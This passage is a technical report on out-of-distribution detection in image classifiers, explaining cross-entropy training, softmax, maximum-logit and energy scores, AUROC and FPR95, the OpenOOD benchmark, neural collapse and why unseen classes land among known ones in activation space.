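# Out-of-distribution detection in classifiers: cross-entropy training and its alternatives

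## The detection task and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even the inputs it will receive in use that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can step in before anyone acts on a meaningless label. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that classifies certain kinds of skin lesion and, in a clinic, receives a picture of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all.

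In the simplest version of the problem, a network trained to tell cats from dogs is shown a photograph of an aeroplane, so both available answers are wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that the network has no particular reason to react differently to aeroplanes, and may label the picture a cat with high confidence if it contains features that separate cats from dogs.

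### From picture to probabilities

The network has two parts. An encoder turns the picture x into a vector z, the activations of the last hidden layer. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network common in this field, z has 512 entries. The space in which these vectors lie is the activation space (many papers say feature space). A linear layer then computes one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits:

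ℓ = Wz + b

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one over the K trained classes:

p(k) = exp(ℓ(k)) / [exp(ℓ(1)) + … + exp(ℓ(K))]

Training adjusts the encoder and the linear layer to minimise a loss function, the training objective. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, write it as a sum over all classes in which every term except that of the correct class y is multiplied by zero, so that for a single picture it comes down to

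L = −log p(y)

A classifier trained on cats and dogs might give a picture of a cat a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.13. If training raises the cat logit to 4, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. If the picture had shown a dog, the original logits would have given a loss of 2.13. A picture of an aeroplane might produce logits of 3 and 0. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 95%, because it divides all the probability between "cat" and "dog". The loss never penalised this because the training data contained no aeroplanes.

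### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of the trained classes. Taken literally, out-of-distribution (OOD) covers inputs from any other distribution, which is too broad to be useful because it groups together two different kinds of shift. A covariate shift changes the appearance of a known class. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats might be given a charcoal drawing of a cat, which still has a correct label. A semantic shift introduces a new class, such as aeroplanes, for which the classifier has no correct label.

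In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the probability of each class given the image unchanged, and semantic shift as the reverse. The definition of semantic shift is an idealisation, since photographs of aeroplanes do not look like photographs of pets, and Wang and colleagues note that common test sets mix the two shifts. In the literature on classifiers, OOD usually means an unseen class, and this report uses it that way unless stated otherwise, so the charcoal cat counts as ID with a covariate shift.

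OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. For the cat-dog network, a fox would be near-OOD and the aeroplane far-OOD. No formula defines the boundary between the two, and it varies across benchmarks.

### Scores, thresholds and the softmax baseline

A detector computes a single number, the detection score S(x), for each input and compares it with a threshold λ. It accepts the input as ID if S(x) is at least λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers flip the sign so that a high score means OOD. The two conventions are equivalent, but the difference can confuse readers comparing papers.

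A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) write that such methods are attractive because they require no retraining, preserve the classifier's accuracy, and need no prior exposure to outliers.

The historical baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". The score is the probability of whichever class comes out on top:

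S(x) = max over k of p(k)

For the aeroplane above, that is 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that such numbers are poor measures of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%. They argued that the score can still be used for detection, because noise only has to score lower than digits, and digits tended to score higher.

### AUROC and FPR95

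Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector because, if 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, with ties counting half.

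Suppose four ID pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD pictures score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which makes twelve pairs of one ID and one OOD picture. The ID pictures at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all three OOD pictures, which gives nine pairs in the right order. The ID picture at 0.4 scores higher than only the OOD picture at 0.2, which gives a tenth. Ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Papers usually print this as 83%, compared with 50% for chance.

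MSP scored fairly well on this measure in its first tests. Its AUROC was 90% on the digits and noise just mentioned. It was 95% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested against pictures of scenes. It was 85% for the digit classifier tested against typeface letters, to which the classifier gave an average top probability of 92%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the example, 95% of four ID pictures means all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4. The outliers at 0.6 and 0.5 then pass too, so FPR95 is two out of three, or 67%.

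Large test sets can behave the same way as this tiny example. A small share of low-scoring ID inputs can lower AUROC only modestly but raise FPR95 sharply. If 90% of ID inputs score above every outlier and the remaining 10% score below every outlier, the AUROC is 90%. But to accept 95% of ID inputs, the threshold must fall within the lowest-scoring 10%, where it also accepts every outlier, so FPR95 is 100%.

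Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report a real case that is nearly as extreme. They tested ODIN, a post-hoc method that rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs the input, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from the SVHN dataset as outliers. The AUROC was 89.9%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. Newer methods show similar gaps. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which builds on the image-text model CLIP, reports an AUROC of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 60.9% on one hard test set.

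Papers define FPR95 in two ways. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, treats ID inputs as the positive class, as does the definition above. Other papers treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. In the worked example, catching all three outliers means flagging every input that scores 0.6 or less, including one of the four ID pictures. The same seven scores therefore give an FPR95 of 67% under the first convention and 25% under the second. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, and some papers that did not say which they used. AUROC is the same under both, which is a decent practical reason for its popularity.

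### The OpenOOD protocol

For years, papers varied as much in their test data as in their metrics. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) surveyed over a hundred papers and found no consistent choice of outlier datasets. Their benchmark fixes the datasets, the splits and the tuning data, and recent papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follow it. The table lists the benchmark's three smaller settings, with the AUROC that Zhang and colleagues measured for MSP on a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy.

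| Training classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation outliers | MSP AUROC, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet | 88.0% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O | 83.3% / 90.1% |

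CIFAR-100 is the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-200 uses 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. In the CIFAR settings, the near/far split is based on content. Near-OOD images show specific objects, as the training images do, while far-OOD images show digits (MNIST, SVHN), surface patterns or scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source collection, so a detector that separates them cannot rely much on differences in image style.

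ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort outliers into near and far groups by meaning. They instead sorted them by how hard they were for existing detectors. The near group contains SSB-hard (980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images). Near-OOD detection is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because the near group was defined that way. On CIFAR-100, where the groups are based on content, MSP does slightly worse on the far group than on the near group.

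OpenOOD provides validation outliers because many detectors have settings to tune. OOD detection is supposed to catch inputs that nobody anticipated, so if a detector is tuned on the test outliers, as in several earlier papers, its score is a poor guide to how it will handle other unfamiliar classes. OpenOOD therefore requires that the test outliers share no classes with the validation outliers or with any example outliers used in training. In the first version of the benchmark, classes did overlap between training and test outliers, which, as Zhang and colleagues admit, turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Validation and test outliers can still come from the same source, however. For CIFAR, the validation outliers come from Tiny ImageNet, whose other classes form a test set, so tuning may still pick up something about the style of those images.

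Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to choosing a new threshold for each outlier dataset, because a deployed system has only one. When they set ODIN's threshold using CIFAR-100 as validation outliers, the detector missed 17% of house-number images, down from 51%, but it flagged about 20% of in-distribution CIFAR-10 images, up from 5%.

Clean test sets are hard to build. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) warns that the risk of such contamination grows as the outliers get closer to the training classes. In an older ImageNet protocol that included Places among its outliers, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same photograph of an igloo in both Places and the ImageNet validation set. These problems alone are reason to be somewhat suspicious of differences of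 a point or two between methods.

A variant of the benchmark tests covariate shift by adding corrupted, restyled and resampled images of known classes to the ID test data. On ImageNet-1K, this lowers the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 76% to 61%, so the score is sensitive to changed appearance as well as to new classes.

### The training objective as a variable

Nearly all post-hoc detectors assume a classifier trained with standard cross-entropy, as Zhang and colleagues note. Each detector relies on what the network learned in training, which would differ under another objective. Does the training objective determine how well OOD inputs can be detected?

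Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Which detectors did well depended strongly on the recipe. The recipes differed in data augmentation, adversarial training, pretraining and schedule, so the study is good evidence that training matters, but it cannot isolate the effect of the loss function.

The effect of the training objective is hard to isolate because a new objective often comes with a new score. Genç and colleagues scored their cross-entropy networks by softmax outputs, and scored their networks trained on distances between examples by the distance to the nearest training example. They describe the result as a comparison of pairings of objective and score. A better AUROC could come from better activations or only from a score that suits those activations.

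Li and colleagues doubt that the choice of objective can solve OOD detection while training uses only the ID classes. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs may place aeroplanes among either, and their argument applies whichever loss was used.

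## What cross-entropy rewards, and what the output scores can see

Cross-entropy depends on the activations z only through the logits, so its gradient with respect to z shows which changes in the activations lower the loss and which don't affect it. This makes more precise the argument that training a cat-dog network doesn't require it to separate aeroplanes from its two classes.

### The gradient and the directions it leaves out

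For one training picture of class y, putting the softmax formula into L = −log p(y) gives

L = −ℓ(y) + log [exp(ℓ(1)) + … + exp(ℓ(K))]

Let y(k) be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The derivative of L with respect to the logit ℓ(k) is then p(k) − y(k). Each logit is ℓ(k) = w(k)·z + b(k), where w(k) is the row of W that belongs to class k, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = sum over k of (p(k) − y(k)) w(k)

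The probabilities sum to one and so do the label entries, which means that the coefficients in this sum add up to zero. The gradient is therefore always a combination of differences between class weights:

∂L/∂z = sum over k ≠ y of p(k) (w(k) − w(y))

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, moving z towards the weights of the correct class and away from those of each wrong class, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that wrong class.

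If a change u in the activations z is orthogonal to every difference between class weight vectors, then w(k)·u is the same for all classes, and adding u to z shifts all the logits by the same amount. Softmax cancels this shift, so neither the loss nor the prediction changes. K weight vectors have at most K − 1 independent differences. For a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this leaves at least 512 − 9 = 503 independent directions in activation space that do not affect the softmax output.

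Suppose a cat-dog network has only two activations and no biases, with class weights of (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog", so that their difference is (2, 0). A picture with activations (2, 0) gets logits of 2 and −2, which give "cat" a probability of 0.982. A picture with activations (2, 5) gets the same logits and therefore the same probability. If the cats all lie near (2, 0) and an aeroplane lands at (2, 5), a detector can easily separate them using the activations, but not using the output alone. This assumes the encoder kept some trace of the difference between the aeroplane and the cats, which it may not have done.

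The number of invisible directions depends on the number of classes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, so subtracting one class's weights from each of the others' gives 999 difference vectors. In a ResNet-18, these may span all 512 dimensions of the activation space, which would leave no invisible directions.

A direction that does not affect the output scores can also be useless for OOD detection. In *WeiPer*, Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024) projected activations onto random directions, which in 512 dimensions are nearly orthogonal to the class weights, and often found similar distributions for ID and OOD inputs. The informative directions in their analysis lay close to the class weights. Their detector therefore makes many copies of the class weights, each with small random perturbations, and one version averages MSP across the copies. This is decent evidence that any single direction the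 output scores ignore will not help much, but hundreds of them together could still be useful, since small differences can add up when a detector measures distance across all of them.

### Why norms keep growing

Tripling the cat picture's activations from (2, 0) to (6, 0) raises the probability of "cat" from 0.982 to 0.99999 and cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.000006. The decision doesn't change, because the picture was already on the correct side of the boundary.

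The same happens for any picture that the network classifies correctly, if we ignore the biases. Multiplying z by a number a > 1 multiplies every gap between the correct logit and a wrong one by a, so the loss falls, but it stays above zero however long z gets. Scaling up the class weights has the same effect. This is why the cross-entropy loss keeps decreasing after training accuracy has reached 100%, as *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) notes.

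The gradient shrinks quickly as z gets longer, though. In the example, its length is 0.036 at (2, 0) and about 0.00001 at (6, 0). Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include, counteracts the growth of z. If a picture is misclassified, a longer z increases the loss.

Training stretches the activations of familiar images along the class weights. As a by-product, unfamiliar images often get lower logits, which helps to detect them. When Granz and colleagues plotted CIFAR-100 images in the logits of a CIFAR-10 network, most were close to zero. Some extended into the cluster of a known class, and the loss has no term to prevent this.

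### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a large family of ReLU networks, confidence approaches certainty as an input moves away from the training data. A ReLU is a hidden unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

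The proof then scales an input x to αx. Beyond some value of α, the scaled input stays in a single region, so each logit changes linearly with α. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others keeps growing, so the softmax probability of its class tends to 1. If two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.2, the gap between their logits, ignoring constants, is 1 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 100, and the top probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99995.

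The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, as ODIN does, only makes their slopes shallower, so the confidence still tends to 1.

Cross-entropy alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data, every bump approaches zero, so the logits do too, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K, even though these networks are also trained with cross-entropy.

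The theorem also requires an unbounded input space. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues concede. It shows that a ReLU classifier has no built-in mechanism for lowering its confidence as inputs get farther from the training data, but it does not explain why a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 confidently assigns a particular image of a house number to one of its classes.

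The paper's proposed fix adds noise images to training, as half of every batch, and penalises the network's highest log-probability on each. Networks trained this way remained confident on images close to the noise, so a stronger version first searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and applies the penalty there. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, with similar test error on the original task. But the theorem still holds for the trained network because it is still a ReLU network.

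In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add an output class for OOD inputs. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared activations, plus a bias. If the activations z grow tenfold, the ordinary logits grow about tenfold and the extra one about a hundredfold, so the extra logit eventually becomes the largest. For ReLU networks, they prove this for almost every direction, under a condition like the one in the original theorem. To detect OOD inputs nearer the training data, the extra class also needs example outliers during training. Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, also reduce far-away confidence, but Rashid and colleagues point out that these networks do not always reduce it to the ideal level.

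The same analysis suggests a simpler fix, layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each input separately. This bounds the logits, so the gap cannot grow without limit. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in ResNets, uses statistics from the training set and does not guarantee such a bound. Vision transformers normally apply layer normalisation just before the final linear layer, so they should avoid the problem. Their detection results, given below, are a good test of how much it matters in practice.

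### Neural collapse

Long training with cross-entropy also arranges the training activations in a regular pattern. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* first reported it in 2020, and its four properties now serve as the definition of neural collapse:

1. The activations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all of them, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and lie as far apart as such an arrangement allows.
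3. The weight vector of each class lines up with the mean of that class, up to a common scale.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

The arrangement in the second property is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For two classes it is a pair of opposite points, and for three it is an equilateral triangle. For K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K − 1), so the means of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart. They span nine dimensions, and the softmax output depends only on the feature vector's components in those dimensions.

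*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) measures the shrinking by comparing the spread of activations within classes with the spread between class means, and finds that the ratio falls as training continues. Collapse occurs in the terminal phase of training, which starts when the network classifies every training example correctly. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) says the conditions for collapse include clean labels and enough training after that point to push the loss towards zero.

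Neural collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that its properties start to appear before the terminal phase of training and then sharpen gradually. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report that earlier layers also collapse, to varying extents.

According to *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), the collapsed arrangement is provably optimal for standard supervised objectives. The gradient above makes this plausible for the class means, since spreading them evenly widens the gaps to all wrong classes at once. But the gradient with respect to z is zero in the invisible directions, so something else, such as weight decay, must make variation within a class vanish there. All four properties describe training data, so they don't determine where the features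 of an unseen class will lie. Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps detection.

### Four scores from the logits

A detector that reads only the logits has to reduce K numbers to one. The four common ways of doing so keep different things. MSP keeps the probability of the top class. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H(x) = −sum over k of p(k) log p(k)

It is low when one class dominates and high when the probability is spread out, so the detection score is −H. The maximum logit is the largest ℓ(k) before softmax. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

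S(x) = log [exp(ℓ(1)) + … + exp(ℓ(K))]

Strictly, the energy is −S, and detectors flag inputs with high energy. The table shows the results for four made-up sets of logits in a three-class network.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 8 | 8.02 |
| 4, 0, −4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 4 | 4.02 |
| 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 8 | 8.69 |
| 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.7 | 1.39 |

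MSP does not distinguish a tie between two strong candidates from a general lack of evidence, as the last two rows show. Entropy does, but neither score changes between the first two rows, where every logit drops by 4. The maximum logit and the energy score both change. One of the 503 directions that softmax ignores can shift all the logits together, and these two scores respond to movement along it. Movement along the other 502 does not affect any score computed from the logits.

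The maximum logit score uses only the largest logit. The energy score uses all of them, but it exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes, and the two scores are nearly equal when one class dominates. A high second logit raises the energy score, making the input look more familiar. In the table, the tie at 8 therefore gets a higher energy score than the clear winner at 8.

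Liu and colleagues explain the weakness of maximum softmax probability (MSP) by noting that its logarithm equals the maximum logit minus S, the log of the summed exponentials of the logits. Familiar inputs tend to have high values of both, so the subtraction removes most of what distinguishes them from unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

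One pair of images is weak evidence, but energy also did better than MSP on average, at least on one measure. On a CIFAR-10 network tested with six outlier datasets, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets, house numbers and textures.

Keeping the scale of the logits has a drawback, because some classes get systematically larger logits than others, whatever the picture shows (*TriScore*, 2026). If "ship" logits are generally high, an unfamiliar object that the network takes for a ship may score higher than a real cat. *TriScore* therefore subtracts the average logits of ID data before computing the energy.

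### Does energy measure the density of inputs?

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". If so, a low score would mean that the input is rare under the training distribution, which is much closer to what a detector needs. The claim spread, and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) calls the alignment provable.

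It rests on a formula that turns the logits of any classifier into a density over inputs:

p(x) = exp(S(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. Cross-entropy does little to make this density match the density of the training data. For example, logits of (4, 0) and (104, 100) give the same probabilities and the same loss, but their energy scores are 4.02 and 104.02, so the implied densities differ by a factor of e^100.

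Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues had already described this as an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). To make the formula describe the data, they added a second training loss that raises S on training images and lowers it on images sampled from the model.

Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy alone pushes S up on training data, because it raises the correct logit and S stays close to that logit. The argument is partly right. A small gradient step directly on the logits changes S in proportion to p(y) minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is positive whenever the correct class holds more than half the probability. But a density can rise in one place only if it falls in another, and cross-entropy has no term that lowers S away from the training data. In a ReLU network, S can grow without limit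 as inputs move away from the training data, and then Z is finite only if the input space is bounded.

In a fully collapsed network the extra freedom disappears, though this does not rescue the claim. The class weights then sum to zero. If the biases do too, the logits of every input average zero, and the energy score becomes

S(x) = −(1/K) × sum over k of log p(k)

This depends only on the softmax probabilities. Energy would still use more of them than MSP does, but it too would only summarize how the network distributes probability among the known classes.

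Training with example outliers can give energy a definite meaning, but energy still doesn't measure density. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) analyses the version in which Liu and colleagues fine-tune the network to give outliers high energy. At the theoretical optimum, S increases linearly with the probability that an input comes from the training data rather than the outliers, while the class probabilities remain those of an ordinary classifier. Training can therefore set the energy separately from the classification, and the energy then reflects a comparison between the two distributions.

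A true density might not help much anyway. Grathwohl and colleagues trained S as a density on CIFAR-10, used it as a detection score, and compared it with the MSP of a plain classifier. The density had an AUROC of 67% against house numbers, where MSP had 93%, and 67% against CIFAR-100, where MSP had 85%. It did better than MSP on only one of four outlier sets, a collection of celebrity faces, where it had 75% and MSP had 62%. The size of the logits explains the energy score's successes better than density does.

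### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Li and colleagues object to all four scores because they measure label uncertainty, meaning doubt about which known class is correct. Out-of-distribution detection instead requires determining whether any known class is correct. The scores can therefore indicate high uncertainty for an ambiguous picture of a known class, and low uncertainty for an unfamiliar picture that looks like a clear case of one.

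The ambiguous pictures came from ImageNet-1K, where many photographs show objects from several classes although the official label names only one. Human annotations identified these multi-label images. Across five networks, including a large one pretrained on internet-scale data, they had much higher average uncertainty than other ID images. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images chosen to have no overlap in meaning with the 1,000 training classes. The AUROC for separating the multi-label images from these outliers was only about 0.6. Apparently real networks seldom give two objects in one photograph the logits that each would get alone. If they did, the energy score should rate the photograph as clearly ID, as it does the tie between two strong classes in the table above.

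Classifiers can also make confident mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Similarly, for networks trained on ImageNet-1K, every logit score performed about as well as chance at detecting the "striped" class of the Textures dataset as out-of-distribution.

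They then measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. On average, MSP accepted 66.5% of the outliers, and the other three scores also accepted more than 60%. Larger pretrained models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest vision transformer.

The output scores can fail even without invisible directions or runaway confidence. The ResNet-18 did badly although it may have no invisible directions, since it has only 512 activations for 1,000 classes. A small vision transformer accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50, although its layer normalisation should protect it from runaway confidence.

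The language experiment used BART, a language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on ID data. Against SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, so the scores did no better than chance at that threshold. Against QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia text, FPR95 ranged from 82.6% to 88.4%.

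For unseen classes, the SNLI figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. The shift is therefore mostly covariate, and if a model classifies SNLI's captions correctly, its high confidence is justified. QNLI is a fairer test because it changes the task as well as the text.

Despite these limitations, the output scores do reasonably well on standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues themselves call MSP simple, popular and "still highly competitive". Across 54 ImageNet models, they found that its AUROC generally rose with classification accuracy, although the correlation was weaker among the most accurate models. In the smaller OpenOOD settings, MSP gets AUROCs of 78% to 91%, evidently because label uncertainty often coincides with unfamiliarity.

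The choice of measure accounts for part of the disagreement. Low-scoring in-distribution inputs can worsen FPR95 much more than AUROC, and these inputs are likely to include ambiguous pictures of known classes.

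## Why unseen classes land among known ones

Some directions of activation space don't affect the output scores, so a detector that uses only those scores can't pick up differences between familiar and unfamiliar pictures that lie in those directions. A detector that reads the activations directly could, but only if the encoder kept the differences. It may not have, because separating the trained classes takes only part of the information in a picture.

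### Information the encoder can drop

*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network whose inputs have two features, x1 and x2. The two classes differ in x1, so the network can classify every example without using x2, but detecting the outliers requires x2. Using the density of the network's activations as a detection score gave an AUROC of 67%. Adding contrastive training, which also teaches the network to tell individual examples apart, raised the AUROC to 100%.

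Suppose the examples of class A lie at (−1, 0), those of class B at (1, 0), and an outlier at (1, 5). An encoder that keeps only the first feature, z = x1, gives both the outlier and class B an activation of 1, so any score computed from z is the same for both. An encoder that keeps both features places the outlier five units away from class B, and a classifier built on it can separate A from B just as accurately.

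In the earlier example with cats at (2, 0) and an aeroplane at (2, 5), the difference was missing from the output but still present in z. If the encoder discards the difference, no computation on z can recover it. If ID and OOD inputs have the same distribution of activations, every score based on those activations has an AUROC of 50%.

Cross-entropy allows the encoder to drop x2 but does not force it to. Winkens and colleagues argue that a supervised network has no incentive to learn more than "the bare minimum necessary to classify", but cross-entropy does not penalise learning more. An encoder that passes x2 on to z, where the linear layer gives it zero weight, has the same cross-entropy loss as one that drops it. Weight decay favours dropping x2, because the encoder weights that carry it add to the penalty without lowering the loss. But a network starts from random weights, which respond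 a little to everything, and training may leave some of that response in place. The toy network's AUROC of 67%, rather than 50%, suggests that its activations still held some trace of the difference in x2, unless the outliers also differed somewhat in x1.

### Dogs among cats

Li and colleagues found a similar overlap with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. The network classified 95% of test images from the known classes correctly, but when they plotted its activations along the two main directions of variation, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. They also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the training activations. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

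If a network is trained to distinguish only cats, aeroplanes and trucks, fur or a face might be enough to identify a cat, and dogs have both. If dogs had been a fourth class, the network would have needed features that separate them from cats.

The experiment is close to a worst case, since dogs resemble one of the trained classes and look nothing like the other two. It also leaves open how much information the encoder had lost. The plot shows two of 512 directions, and a small but consistent difference between cats and dogs could exist in the others without much affecting a distance that combines all 512. The low AUROC shows only that one detector failed. Finding out whether any detector could have succeeded would require training a classifier on the activations of both cats and dogs.

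### What a linear oracle measures

Li and colleagues ran that kind of test on larger networks. They collected activations from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, using ID images and outliers from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each network and outlier set, they trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and measured its AUROC on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on labelled examples of the outliers it will be tested on, which a real detector never has. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from ID images.

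They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% an irreducible error, which no detector using those activations can remove. Across twelve models of increasing size, the gap on ImageNet-OOD shrank very slowly. It was still over 5% for the largest, ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained with the DINOv2 method on 142 million images.

A linear classifier can only measure linear separation, so "irreducible" is too strong. Suppose a network has a single activation, which is −1 for half of the ID images, 1 for the other half, and 0 for every outlier. A linear score either rises or falls with the activation, so it ranks the outliers above half of the ID images and below the other half, for an AUROC of 50%. The distance to the nearest ID activation is 0 for every ID image and 1 for every outlier, which gives an AUROC of 100%. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors are also non-linear,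 so they could in principle beat the oracle.

The best possible performance of any detector that uses only z depends on the ratio of ID to OOD activation density at each point. A more flexible classifier, trained on enough labelled outliers, would estimate that ratio better than a linear one. This limit applies only to the last layer, since earlier layers may contain information that the last one lacks.

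For every model, the best of six standard detectors had a lower AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than the oracle, a linear classifier. The detectors therefore left some useful information unused, partly because distance scores also count directions that don't help detect these outliers. The oracle is a good guide to how much labelled outliers would help, but it doesn't prove that the remaining error can't be reduced.

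The 5% figure for DINOv2 is also weak evidence about cross-entropy. DINOv2 learns from images without class labels, so its remaining error can't come from an objective that rewards only the separation of known classes. A small network trained on three classes is much better evidence that such an objective causes errors.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain premises, a trained network must discard some of the information that OOD detection needs. The paper considers classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as satellite photographs or microscope slides of colon tissue. Knowing that a picture is a slide doesn't help to decide which tissue it shows, because all the pictures are slides. A network that has discarded this information may fail to detect that a handwritten digit is not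 a slide.

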